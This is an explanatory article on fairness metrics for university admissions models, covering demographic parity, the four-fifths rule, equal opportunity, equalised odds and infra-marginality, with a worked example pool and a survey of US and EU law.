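# Fairness metrics for predictive models of university admission, and their limits

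## Admissions models and what a fairness audit compares

University admissions models turn the contents of an application, such as grades, courses, test scores and essays, into a score. Depending on the model, the score estimates how likely the admissions committee is to accept the applicant or how likely the applicant is to do well as a student. A fairness audit groups applicants by an attribute such as race, sex or family income and compares how the model treats each group. It does this with group-fairness metrics, such as the share of each group that gets in or the share of each group's promising applicants whom the model passes over. For the same applicants, a model can favor a group by one metric and disadvantage it by another, in large part because of the kind of data that admissions offices hold.

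Klasik (2025) points out in *College Admissions* that most American colleges accept most of their applicants. Colleges in the three most competitive categories of the Barron's ratings made up 21% of all colleges in 2019 and had 11% of the students. These are the colleges that have to choose among applicants who could nearly all do the work, and where a ranking model can help.

### Models of decisions and models of success

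Some models predict the admissions committee's decisions. They are trained on past applications and the decisions made on them, and the score for a new applicant estimates the probability that the committee would admit that person. Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support*, built a model like this from 59,833 applications to a selective, engineering-focused American university. They used a gradient-boosted decision tree, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. They trained it on three admissions cycles and tested it on a fourth. The model used 302 raw features of each application to predict whether the applicant was admitted.

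Other models predict outcomes after enrolment, such as first-year grades or graduation. Their training data come from former students, so the data cover only people the university admitted.

Decision models and success models are easy to confuse because universities often build the first when they want the second. Lee and colleagues note that academic merit usually means predicted success if admitted. Yet their own model is trained on committee decisions, and they use two proxies for the merit of the applicants it ranks highly: how many of them the university had actually admitted or waitlisted, and how well they did on standardised tests. The practical reason for working this way is that a university has a decision on file for every applicant but grades only for those who enrolled.

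The substitution is harmless if the committee judged well. But if the committee undervalued one group, a decision model that copied it perfectly would still make no errors in any group, because the model's errors are defined as departures from the committee's decisions. An auditor who counted only errors would miss the undervaluation.

Investigators also use decision models to examine an admissions committee's conduct, rather than to select applicants. To test for discrimination, they fit a statistical model to a university's past decisions and check whether race still predicts admission once the model accounts for grades, test scores and the rest of the file. Expert witnesses for both sides did this in the lawsuit against Harvard.

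### What universities use

Most of the tools that universities describe publicly are narrower than a model that ranks whole applicants. Virginia Tech (2025) announced a new way of scoring application essays after receiving a record 57,622 first-year applications. The class has about 7,000 seats (Gecker, 2025, *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*). Two people used to score each essay on a 12-point scale, and a third stepped in if their scores differed by more than four points. Now one person and one language model score it, and a second person reads the essay if the two scores differ by more than two points. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), the model only confirms the human score, and staff make every admission decision.

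Gecker reports that the model was trained on past essays and the scoring rubric. It therefore closely resembles a decision model, because its target is a judgement by staff and not anything the student did later. Virginia Tech describes the model as rigorously tested for fairness but does not name the metric in either document. Even as a second opinion, the model affects applicants, because a three-point gap sends an essay to another reader. An audit could measure whether such gaps are more common in some groups than in others.

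The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill confirmed that automated software reviews essays for grammar and writing, and contract documents date the practice to 2019, according to the student newspaper The Daily Tar Heel's *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025). The university says on its website that trained human evaluators assess every application. At North Carolina State University, AI summarises the main data from the application and transcript before a person reads the file, its head of enrolment said in ABC11's *AI is new tool for some universities and colleges*. At the California Institute of Technology, applicants who submit a research project discuss it on video with a chatbot, and faculty members then review the recording, Gecker reports.

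Universities have also ranked whole applicants. The University of Texas at Austin used a system called GRADE for graduate admissions until 2020. The university that Lee and colleagues studied used to set the order in which it read applications by test score, and began exploring model scores as a replacement after it made the tests optional.

Nobody has a good count of how many colleges use AI in admissions. On 7 September 2026 the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, how and how widely colleges use it, and how they ensure that the outputs "are accurate and treat applicants impartially". The committee also cited reports that some schools use AI for final decisions or are considering it, without naming any. The chairman, Tim Walberg, hopes the answers will show whether Congress should act, according to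 Mitchell (2026), in *House Ed Committee Investigates How AI Affects College Admissions*. Any answer on impartiality will depend on what the colleges or the investigators compare.

### The law in the United States and the European Union

In June 2023 the US Supreme Court held, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, that race-conscious admissions violate the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment. Until then, selective colleges could consider an applicant's race as one factor among many. Anyone building a ranking model must now exclude race from the inputs.

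Lee and colleagues simulated that change by deleting 12 race-related features and retraining the model. Under-represented minorities (Black, Latino, Native American and Pacific Islander applicants) accounted for 53% of the top-ranked fifth of applicants under the original model and 20% under the model without race. These groups made up 16% of all applicants and 51% of those the university actually admitted. The researchers needed each applicant's race to make this comparison, even for the model that did not use it. They expect the ruling to bar ranking methods that use demographic data to adjust the order of applicants, but an audit only compares groups in a finished ranking.

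The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems "intended to be used to determine access or admission" to educational institutions at all levels as "high-risk", a category that carries extra duties. The European Commission's reasons are that such systems can set the course of a person's education and career and can perpetuate historical discrimination. *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Its Implications for AI in Education* (Limante, 2026) gives software that evaluates applications, transcripts and test scores to determine eligibility as an example of a high-risk system. Its examples of systems that are not high-risk are a chatbot that answers questions about admission and a platform that suggests degree programmes to school pupils.

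There are exceptions for systems with a minor role, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. No exception applies if the system profiles people, and a score that predicts an individual's performance looks a lot like profiling. Under draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk, according to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Having people make the final decisions, the assurance that American universities give most often, would therefore not take a system out of the high-risk category in Europe.

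These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The duties include risk management, data governance and human oversight, and the company that supplies a system must have ways to detect and correct bias that could lead to discrimination. The July amendment also allows organisations that use high-risk systems, not just their suppliers, to process sensitive personal data for this purpose where strictly necessary. A European university could therefore have a legal basis for using data on ethnicity to audit its admissions software, although the Act does not specify which metric the university should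 compute.

### From a score to a decision

A university with a fixed number of places ranks applicants by score and admits them from the highest score down until the places run out. The score of the last person admitted is the cut-off, *t*. Applicant *i* with score *s<sub>i</sub>* gets a place if *s<sub>i</sub>* ≥ *t*.

The cut-off therefore depends on the strength of the applicant pool, not on a fixed standard of adequacy. If a few hundred more strong candidates apply next year, *t* goes up, and some applicants are rejected with files that would have got them in this year. A bank can lend to everyone whose risk of default is low enough, but a university that admits one more applicant from one group has to turn away someone else. This constraint applies to every proposal to change one group's admission rate.

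Scores can also be too coarse to fill the places exactly. Lee and colleagues compared their model with a simpler ranking, by the highest mathematics course taken and then by test score. So many applicants tied in the simpler ranking that 21% of them fell in the top 20% of scores. A second criterion or a lottery then has to separate applicants with the same score.

In practice the cut-off may determine whose application is read first rather than who is admitted. Lee and colleagues divided applicants into ten equal bands by predicted probability of admission and treated the top two bands as the pool that officers would read first. In the test year that pool held about 3,100 people, and the university made fewer than 800 offers, so most people in it received none. Applicants outside the pool could still be at a disadvantage because, according to the researchers, officers add good candidates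 to the class as they read, and the class may fill up before they reach the last applications.

### Groups, labels and four counts

Auditors need to know which group each applicant belongs to, and they depend on what the university recorded. Lee and colleagues, for example, had no data on family income, so they counted applicants who had received an application fee waiver as low-income.

It also needs an outcome, which is what the model should predict, and a label, which is the recorded value of that outcome. If the outcome is graduation, the label is an entry in the registrar's database, which may be wrong, or missing because the applicant never enrolled.

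The base rate of a group is the share of its applicants who have the positive outcome:

base rate = applicants in the group with the positive outcome ÷ all applicants in the group

Base rates depend heavily on the choice of label, even when the applicants and the committee's decisions stay the same. In the test year of Lee and colleagues' data, the university admitted 5.0% of applicants and put another 16.1% on the waiting list. With "admitted" as the label, the base rate calculated from their published shares is about 16% for under-represented minorities and 3% for everyone else, a ratio of more than five to one. If the waiting list also counts as positive, which is reasonable when the aim is to find everyone who met the standard, the base rates become about 27% and 20%.

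Once a cut-off is set, each applicant falls into one of four cells in a table called a confusion matrix, based on the model's decision and what the outcome is or would be.

| | Would succeed | Would not succeed |
|---|---|---|
| **Model admits** | true positive | false positive |
| **Model rejects** | false negative | true negative |

When a model predicts how well applicants will do, a false negative is a lost opportunity, a person who would have done well but did not get in. A false positive is a person who got in and did not do well. For a decision model, the columns become "committee would admit" and "committee would not admit", so a false negative is a disagreement with the committee over someone it wanted and the model ranked too low.

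Many fairness metrics are ratios of these counts, calculated separately for each group. They differ mainly in the denominator, which can be all the applicants in a group, those who would succeed, or those the model admits.

### The example pool

Every metric can be computed on the same invented pool of 2,000 applicants, 1,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B, who compete for 600 places. The outcome is success after enrolment, such as graduation. A model gives each applicant one of three scores, and the scores are exactly right in both groups. For example, 60% of the applicants with a score of 0.6 in each group would succeed. Everyone who gets an offer accepts it.

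| Score (probability of success) | Applicants in A | Applicants in B | Expected successes in A | Expected successes in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 200 | 360 | 180 |
| 0.6 | 400 | 400 | 240 | 240 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 400 | 60 | 120 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **660** | **540** |

The base rates are therefore 66% in group A and 54% in group B. The groups differ only in their mix of applicants, with more at the top in A and more at the bottom in B. The example takes that difference as given. The metrics would be the same whether it came from better schools, more money for tutoring, or something else.

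Exactly 600 applicants have a score of 0.9, so a cut-off of 0.9 fills the places with no ties to break. The university admits 400 people from group A and 200 from group B, and can expect 0.9 × 600 = 540 of them to succeed. No other choice of 600 people does better on that count, because replacing anyone at 0.9 with someone at 0.6 lowers the expected number of successes by 0.3. (That 540 is also the number of expected successes in the whole of group B is a coincidence.)

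Sorting each group into the four cells gives these expected numbers:

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted, succeed (true positives) | 360 | 180 | 540 |
| Admitted, do not succeed (false positives) | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Rejected, would have succeeded (false negatives) | 300 | 360 | 660 |
| Rejected, would not have succeeded (true negatives) | 300 | 440 | 740 |

Most of the 660 false negatives result from the shortage of places, not from poor prediction. In the pool, 1,200 applicants would succeed, but there is room for only 600, so even a perfect model would turn away 600 who would have done well. Better prediction could reduce the false negatives by at most 60.

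The two rows for rejected applicants exist only because the pool is invented. A real university would find out how its 600 students did, but not how the other 1,400 applicants would have done there.

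## Equal admission rates across groups

Demographic parity, the simplest of the group-fairness metrics, needs only the university's admission decisions and each applicant's group. It holds when every group has the same admission rate:

admission rate = admitted applicants in the group ÷ all applicants in the group

When the rates are unequal, auditors report the gap as a difference or as a ratio:

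difference = higher rate − lower rate

ratio = lower rate ÷ higher rate

When two groups have equal admission rates, the difference between the rates is 0 and their ratio is 1. In the example pool, the university admits 400 of the 1,000 applicants in group A and 200 of the 1,000 in group B. The rates are 40% and 20%, so the difference is 20 percentage points and the ratio is 0.5.

At a very selective university, the ratio and the difference can give different impressions. If it admits 6% of one group and 3% of another, the ratio is again 0.5, but the difference is only 3 percentage points. The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts admissions or rejections. The same university rejects 94% and 97% of the two groups, and the ratio of those rates is 0.97.

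### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for the ratio comes from US employment guidelines (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, 1978). Under these guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". The employer then has to justify the selection procedure, for example by showing that test scores predict job performance. The example pool's ratio of 0.5 is well below the 0.8 threshold.

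Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the 80% threshold to California guidance from 1972 and find no official reason for it. According to one account of a meeting of the drafters, it was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and others who wanted 90%. The drafters also wanted a statistical test, but thought it impractical for the staff who would enforce the guidance, so they put a simple ratio first.

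The ratio of admission rates does not account for the number of applicants. A department that admits 4 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women has a ratio of 0.75 and fails the four-fifths rule, although admitting one more woman would close the gap. With 10,000 applicants in each group, rates of 20% and 18% give a ratio of 0.9, which passes, although chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in a thousand. Watkins and Chen report that the guidelines make exceptions in both directions and that courts give more weight to significance tests than to the rule. In one case, a federal court decided that meeting the four-fifths threshold was not a sufficient defence.

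They mainly object to fairness software that computes this ratio and labels it "disparate impact". In law, disparate impact is a finding that a neutral-looking policy unlawfully disadvantages a group. Before making that finding, a court also has to decide which populations to compare, whether the policy caused the gap, and whether the employer had a good enough reason for the policy.

### Unequal rates in US education law

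Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, including those at nearly all American universities. For decades the Department of Education's regulations under Title VI also covered neutral policies with discriminatory effects. If a policy burdened one race more than others, the university had to show that the policy was necessary and that no less discriminatory alternative existed. In 2001 the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that private plaintiffs could not sue under such regulations, which left enforcement to the government.

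On 24 July 2026 the Department of Education (2026) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations, with immediate effect. The Justice Department had issued a similar rule for its own regulations in December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The education department's civil rights office will now enforce Title VI only against intentional discrimination and discriminatory harassment, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody's alert *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI* (2026). Unequal admission rates alone therefore no longer give the office grounds to act.

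The Department of Education argues that the old provisions allowed demographic data alone to establish a violation, and in effect required racial balancing. That overstates what a gap in admission rates could prove, since a university could defend its policy as necessary. But a gap could be enough to start an investigation, so a university that wanted to avoid one had a reason to keep its rates close together.

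Admission rates still have some legal relevance. Nixon Peabody notes that California, New York, Illinois and other states may still hold universities liable for the effects of their policies. Universities must also keep compliance data and give it to the department on request, and this data can help them defend against claims of intentional discrimination. The federal change may not last. The department skipped the usual public comment period, and the firm expects a court challenge.

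In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the employment guidelines containing the four-fifths rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, that would rescind the agency's interpretive parts of the guidelines.

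### The cost of equal rates in the example pool

To give both groups the same admission rate, the university has to admit 300 people from each. In group A, it admits 300 of the 400 applicants with a score of 0.9, perhaps by lottery. In group B, it admits all 200 applicants with a score of 0.9 and 100 of the 400 with a score of 0.6. The table also shows the smallest change that would satisfy the four-fifths rule.

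| | Highest scores first | Four-fifths rule | Equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted from A | 400 | 333 | 300 |
| Admitted from B | 200 | 267 | 300 |
| Ratio of admission rates | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Expected successes | 540 | 520 | 510 |
| Success among those admitted from A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Success among those admitted from B | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Each swap lowers the expected number of successes by 0.3, so 100 swaps lower it by 30. The 200 people from group B who would have been admitted anyway do as well as before, but the extra 100 succeed less often, which brings the average success rate of the group's admitted students down to 80%.

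This calculation uses separate cut-offs for the two groups. Since the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling, American universities cannot set cut-offs by race, so they cannot enforce demographic parity between races this way, though they can still measure it.

### A metric without outcomes

The main advantage of demographic parity is that it needs no outcome data, so the missing outcomes of rejected applicants do not matter. Biased labels cannot distort it either. If a model copies the decisions of a committee that undervalued group B, the group's low admission rate is still visible, even though counting the model's errors against those decisions would miss the problem.

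Admission rates do not show why one group is admitted less often than another. Suppose the scores in group B were wrong, and half of the applicants who scored 0.6 really had a 90% chance of success. The university would be turning away 200 excellent applicants, but the ratio of admission rates would still be 0.5, the same as if the scores were right. Gaps can also arise from where people apply, as in graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, when women applied more often to departments that admitted few people. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) shows that every group metric based only on observed statistics has this limitation, because two different causal processes can produce identical data but call for different judgements about fairness.

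Hardt, Price and Srebro object in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) that a model can satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other. In the example pool, the university could fill all 300 of group B's places with applicants who scored 0.3. It would then reject the group's 200 strongest applicants and could expect only 90 of the 300 it admitted to succeed, but the ratio of the two groups' admission rates would still be 1. A model with little training data on one group may choose this badly by accident. Dwork and colleagues warn in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012) that an institution might also pick weak members of a group on purpose and later use their poor results to justify discriminating against the group.

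Equal admission rates can also disadvantage the group with the larger share of qualified applicants. In a teaching example from Google's *Fairness*, a university has 20 places for 80 majority and 20 minority applicants. It admits 16 majority and 4 minority applicants, 20% of each group, and all of them are qualified. But 35 of the majority applicants (44%) and 15 of the minority applicants (75%) are qualified, so a qualified applicant's chance of admission is 46% in the majority and 27% in the minority.

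Hardt and colleagues also object that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ. A model that accepted exactly the people who would succeed would accept 66% of group A and 54% of group B. This matters less for a university with a fixed number of places. Group A has 660 future successes and group B has 540, so with perfect foresight the university could fill its 600 places with 300 from each group, equalizing the rates without reducing the number of successes. Equal rates lose 30 successes in the example because the model identifies only 200 people in group B as near-certain to succeed, and the university has to fill the other 100 places with applicants whose predicted chances are lower.

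### How outreach lowers the ratio

The admission rate is the number of students admitted divided by the number of applicants, so it falls when more people apply and the university admits the same students. Suppose that the university in the example runs a recruitment campaign in the schools that serve group B. Another 500 people from the group apply, all with a score of 0.3, and none gets in. Group B still has 200 places, but now out of 1,500 applicants, so its rate falls from 20% to 13.3%, and the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.33.

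Nobody from group B has lost a place, and the university has considered applications from 500 more people. But an auditor who compared the two years by this metric alone would conclude that the university had become less fair.

Discouraging applications has the opposite effect. If the 400 applicants from group B with a score of 0.3 had never applied, the university would have admitted 200 of the group's 600 applicants, or 33.3%. The ratio would then be 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule, although the university would have admitted no more people from the group.

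The 1978 guidelines make exceptions for both problems. A large gap may not count as adverse impact if special recruiting has made a group's applicants atypical, and a small one may count if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. To apply either exception, an auditor needs not only the admission rates but also some knowledge of how the university recruits and, ideally, the scores of the additional applicants.

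A university that enforced equal rates after the campaign would also have to move more places from group A to group B. It would admit 24% of each group, 240 people from A and 360 from B, and expected successes would fall from 510 to 492. The extra places for group B would go to applicants with a score of 0.6, who were in the pool before the campaign, not to the people it recruited.

Comparing the admitted class with a fixed population, such as everyone leaving school in the state that year, would avoid this problem. But the gap would then reflect both the university's decisions and people's choices about whether to apply, and an auditor examining the decisions would have to separate the two.

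### Bonuses and quotas in Chile

The academic loss from equal admission rates in a real applicant pool depends on how much weaker the additional students are than the ones they replace. *Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* (Mathioudakis, Castillo and colleagues, 2020) estimated this loss for a sought-after engineering degree at a large Chilean university. The engineering school ranks applicants by a weighted sum of high-school grades and standardised test scores, with 45% of the weight on mathematics.

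The researchers used the first-year university grades of about 3,000 students admitted between 2010 and 2014 to find the weights that best predicted performance. High-school grades got 48% of the weight, natural sciences 27%, mathematics 24% and language less than 2%. They then ranked about 3,500 people who had taken the 2017 tests and listed the degree among their preferences. Under these weights, applicants from richer families and private schools were admitted at higher rates than those from poorer families and public schools. Men were also admitted at a higher rate than women, but the gap was smaller.

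One study simulated three remedies: changing the weights for everyone, adding bonus points to the scores of the disadvantaged group, and reserving a share of the places for it. Bonuses and quotas are equivalent because both admit the highest-scoring people within each group, so for any bonus there is a quota that admits exactly the same students. For income and school type, both worked better than changing the weights.

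The search for the best policy maximised the admitted students' expected first-year grades, minus a penalty for the gap in admission rates. The best bonus was 30 points for low income and 35 for attending a public school, but only 9.4 for gender. The top applicant had about 833 points and the last one admitted had between 722 and 733, so the two larger bonuses were each roughly a third of the difference.

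Bonuses and quotas could almost eliminate the gaps by income and school type, with what the researchers call "little loss" in expected grades. They show the loss in a graph but give no figure in the text. A small loss is plausible because the Chilean scores are much finer than those in the example pool, and many applicants are close to the cut-off. In the example pool, nobody scores between 0.9 and 0.6, so every swap causes a large loss. Mathioudakis and colleagues also point out that scores predict grades imprecisely. The weaker the prediction, the less a university can expect to lose by admitting someone with a slightly lower score.

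But the loss is a forecast, because nobody admitted students under these policies. The researchers assumed that the relationship between scores and grades among past students would also hold for students admitted because of a bonus. They defend this assumption by pointing out that their model includes the test scores and school grades that determined admission. But some of the new students could have lower scores than almost anyone in the earlier classes, and the forecast for them extends a straight line past nearly all the data. The university's records also lacked family income, so the researchers could not check whether poorer students earned the same grades as richer students with the same scores. The loss from admitting more poorer students would be smaller than forecast if they earned better grades, and larger if they earned worse ones.

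## Equal error rates across groups

Demographic parity ignores how applicants would have done as students. Equal opportunity looks only at those who would succeed, and it holds when every group has the same true positive rate:

true positive rate = admitted applicants in the group who would succeed ÷ all applicants in the group who would succeed

Equalised odds adds a second condition, that every group also has the same false positive rate:

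false positive rate = admitted applicants in the group who would not succeed ÷ all applicants in the group who would not succeed

Hardt and colleagues named both metrics in 2016, though the psychometrician Nancy Cole had proposed the first in 1973 for selection by test scores.

In the example pool, with the cut-off at 0.9, the university admits 360 of the 660 people in group A who would succeed (54.5%) and 180 of the 540 in group B (33.3%). It admits 40 of the 340 people in A who would not succeed (11.8%) and 20 of the 460 in B (4.3%). Applicants from A are more likely to be admitted whether or not they would succeed, so the model fails both metrics, even though its scores are exactly right.

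A perfect model can satisfy both metrics even when base rates differ. With 600 places, the university could use such a model to admit 330 of the 660 applicants in group A who would succeed and 270 of the 540 in group B. Each group would then have a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of zero.

### What each error costs

A false negative harms the applicant more than the university, because somebody else takes the place and the university loses only the difference between the two students' prospects. After a false positive, the student may leave with debts and no degree, and someone who would have finished has missed out on the place.

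Reich (2021), in *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information*, focuses on false negatives because they keep qualified people from an opportunity, and sees less reason to equalise false positive rates. On that view, the equal opportunity metric is enough.

In *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction*, Dunkelau and Duong (2022) argue for the stricter metric, equalised odds, in early-warning systems. These systems flag enrolled students at risk of failing so that staff can help them. Students are worse off if they are struggling and not flagged, or flagged when they are doing well, so both errors matter. If more minority students are at risk, a system with equal error rates also directs more of the help to them.

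Their other argument concerns the source of group differences in the data. Some researchers assume that the groups are actually equal and that any measured difference comes from discrimination or bad measurement, which supports demographic parity. Others assume that the records reflect real differences, which supports equalised odds. Dunkelau and Duong apply the second assumption to performance prediction even if teachers grade unfairly, because a student's final average follows from the earlier grades, fair or not.

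Only part of this carries over to admissions. The argument about grades works when the outcome is itself a grade, but unfair grades are a biased measure if the university wants to know what applicants are capable of. Applicants who would not succeed still want a place, whereas students who do not need help would rather not be flagged. The number of places is also fixed, while a university can usually tutor one more student without taking the tutor away from another.

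### Equalising the rates in the example pool

To equalise true positive rates, the university has to use separate cut-offs, as it did for equal admission rates. It admits about 314 of the 400 people in group A who scored 0.9. It admits all 200 people in group B who scored 0.9 and about 86 of those who scored 0.6. The table compares this with the best way of satisfying equalised odds.

| | Highest scores first | Equal opportunity | Equalised odds |
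|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted from A | 400 | 314 | 319 |
| Admitted from B | 200 | 286 | 281 |
| True positive rate in A | 54.5% | 42.9% | 42.4% |
| True positive rate in B | 33.3% | 42.9% | 42.4% |
| False positive rate in A | 11.8% | 9.2% | 11.4% |
| False positive rate in B | 4.3% | 11.8% | 11.4% |
| Expected successes | 540 | 514 | 509 |

Equal opportunity reduces the expected number of successes by 26, slightly less than the reduction of 30 under equal admission rates. It also reverses the gap in false positive rates, because each extra student admitted from group B has a 40% chance of not succeeding.

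To close that second gap, the university would have to deliberately choose weaker applicants from group A, admitting about 23 with a score of 0.6 while rejecting about 105 with a score of 0.9. Expected successes would fall to 509, fewer than under equal admission rates. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that equalised odds requires a model to be as inaccurate for every group as it is for the group it predicts worst. Their method does this with a lottery for applicants whose scores fall between two cut-offs.

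In their own test, the metrics ranked differently. They used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and imagined a lender that profits from borrowers with at least an 82% chance of avoiding default. One cut-off for all races earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. But the lender had no limit on the number of loans, so these figures are a poor guide to how much a university would lose under each metric.

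### Infra-marginality

Suppose the university has no limit on places and admits everyone in either group with a score of at least 0.6. The university admits 800 people from group A, of whom 600 succeed (75%), and 600 from group B, of whom 420 succeed (70%). The true positive rates are 91% in A and 78% in B.

The university set the same bar for both groups, but an investigator might wrongly conclude from the success rates alone that it had lowered the bar for group B, or from the true positive rates alone that it had raised it.

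The averages differ because half of the students admitted from A scored 0.9, but only a third of those from B did. A group's success rate includes everyone above the bar, however far above, so it doesn't show where the bar is. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. To find the bar, an investigator has to look at the applicants who only just got in, who have a 60% chance of success in both groups.

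Averages can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose the university still admits everyone from A with at least 0.6 but rejects half of the people in B who scored 0.6. It now admits 400 people from B, and 300 of them (75%) succeed. This is the same success rate as in A, even though the university rejected 200 people in B whom it would have admitted as members of A. The true positive rate in B drops to 56%, but since the rates were already unequal under a common bar, the investigator could not tell how much of the gap came from discrimination.

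### The critique by Corbett-Davies and Goel

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that infra-marginality makes error rates poor measures of fairness in general. When groups have different base rates, the distributions of their members' true chances must differ too, whatever information the model uses, so a single cut-off will usually produce unequal error rates.

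Outreach distorts error rates as well as admission rates. Of the 500 extra applicants the recruitment campaign brought in from group B, about 150 would have succeeded, so the group's true positive rate falls from 33% to 26%. Its false positive rate also falls, from 4.3% to 2.5%.

In a longer version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) show how equalising the rates can do harm. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of White Americans have diabetes. If doctors screen everyone whose estimated risk is at least 1.5%, they test 79% of Asian Americans without diabetes and 67% of White Americans without it. To equalise these false positive rates, doctors would have to skip some people above the threshold, test some below it, or both. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for almost every set of risk distributions, the best policy violates both demographic parity and equal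 false positive rates. Even if the rates matched, a tiny change in one group's distribution would make them differ.

The medical example is stronger than any in admissions, because testing one patient takes nothing from another. When the university in the example pool adopts equal opportunity, 86 people from group A lose places and 86 from group B gain them. Whether that is worth 26 fewer successes depends on what the university values. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a single cut-off is not always best. They give the example of education, where a diverse class may benefit everyone and justify different standards for different groups.

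The 2023 version also argues that a university following a formal fairness metric will typically admit a class that is both less diverse and less well prepared than it could have had by pursuing those two aims directly. In the example pool, equalised odds gives 281 students from group B and 509 successes, whereas admitting the highest scorers within each group could give 290 students from B and 513 successes. Equal opportunity does better. It gives 286 students from B and 514 successes, the most the university can expect with that many students from B.

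Corbett-Davies and colleagues also think the usual error rates don't fit admissions well, because admission itself affects whether someone graduates. A rejected applicant may earn a degree elsewhere. They therefore use causal versions of the metrics, which can classify applicants by what would happen if this university admitted them. The example pool already counts successes this way.

### Replies and counter-replies

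Hardt and colleagues had already acknowledged that their metrics cannot prove a model fair or unfair. They meant the metrics to show where to investigate further.

They also argued that the metrics give institutions a reason to improve their predictions. If a model cannot identify the qualified people in a small group, the institution normally rejects them. Under equal opportunity, the harm falls on the institution instead, because it must accept more people who later do poorly. It can reduce that harm by collecting better data.

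Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that unequal error rates need not come from poor information. They examined predictions of violent reoffending in Broward County, Florida. Given one defendant who reoffended and one who did not, the model ranked the reoffender as higher risk 76% of the time among Black defendants and 75% among White defendants. Yet the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. They then made the predictions for Black defendants worse by averaging the risks of dissimilar people. The false positive rates became equal only when the model ranked Black defendants correctly 57% of the time, barely better than guessing.

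This shows that an institution can satisfy such a metric by discarding information, which is the opposite of what Hardt and colleagues intended. At a selective university, though, knowing less about group B would usually lower that group's true positive rate and widen the gap. The university would have to discard information about group A to close the gap, and would admit weaker students as a result. So the university still has an incentive to learn more about group B, if it cares how its students do.

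Reich gives a reason to care about the gap even when everyone faces the same cut-off. Predictions made with incomplete information fall closer to the average than people's true abilities do. If the model's inputs are correlated with group membership, each group's predictions shrink towards a different average, and qualified people from the lower-scoring group tend to get lower scores than qualified people from the other group. This can happen even if the model does not use group membership. Reich used American adults' assets, debts and income to predict whether they had paid their rent, mortgage and utilities in every month of 2014. The model had no data on education, but at every cut-off it approved a smaller share of the reliable payers with no education beyond high school than of those with more education.

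The disagreement is therefore about which applicants a university should treat alike. A common bar gives the same decision to applicants with the same score, while equal opportunity gives the same chance of admission to applicants who would succeed. The university can check only the first condition when it makes the decision.

### How people judge the gaps

*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people object to unequal performance when they know the groups differ. Its 85 participants, most with some technical training, rated imaginary systems for predicting cancer in two races. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated three combined systems, with accuracies of 88% for both races, 83% for both, or 88% for A and 78% for B.

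Participants preferred equal accuracy when the separate models were equally accurate or when they had no information about those models. When the separate models' accuracy differed by ten percentage points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference. That system had a statistically significant lead over the 83% type of system and a weaker lead over the 88% type. Participants were also more willing to accept a difference when the group with better predictions had less training data, which suggests that they cared whether the gap came from neglect.

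The participants' preference for 88% and 78% over 88% for both races is odd, since the unequal system is worse for one race and better for neither. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants used the separate models as a reference point. Some may have found the equal system implausible. The experiment asked about accuracy in medicine, where there were no limited places to allocate, so it is weak evidence of how applicants would judge unequal true positive rates in admissions.

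### Noisier records for one group

Error rates can differ between equally able groups if the university has less reliable information about one of them. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2026) models a school that wants the most skilled applicants but sees only records such as grades, letters and test scores. Skill *q* follows the same bell curve in both groups, with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². Each record equals the applicant's skill plus random noise, and the noise is larger for group B.

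The school knows all this and makes the best possible estimate of each applicant's skill. It first corrects the records for any systematic bias, such as weaker letters for one group. Then it takes a weighted average of the corrected records and the mean skill *μ*, giving each record a weight of 1 divided by the variance of its noise. If *P* is the sum of those weights for a group, the estimates for that group have mean *μ* and

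variance of estimates = *σ*² × *P* ÷ (1/*σ*² + *P*)

When records are noisy, *P* is small, so the estimates for group B cluster around the mean. A selective school admits the applicants with the highest estimates, and fewer of them are from B.

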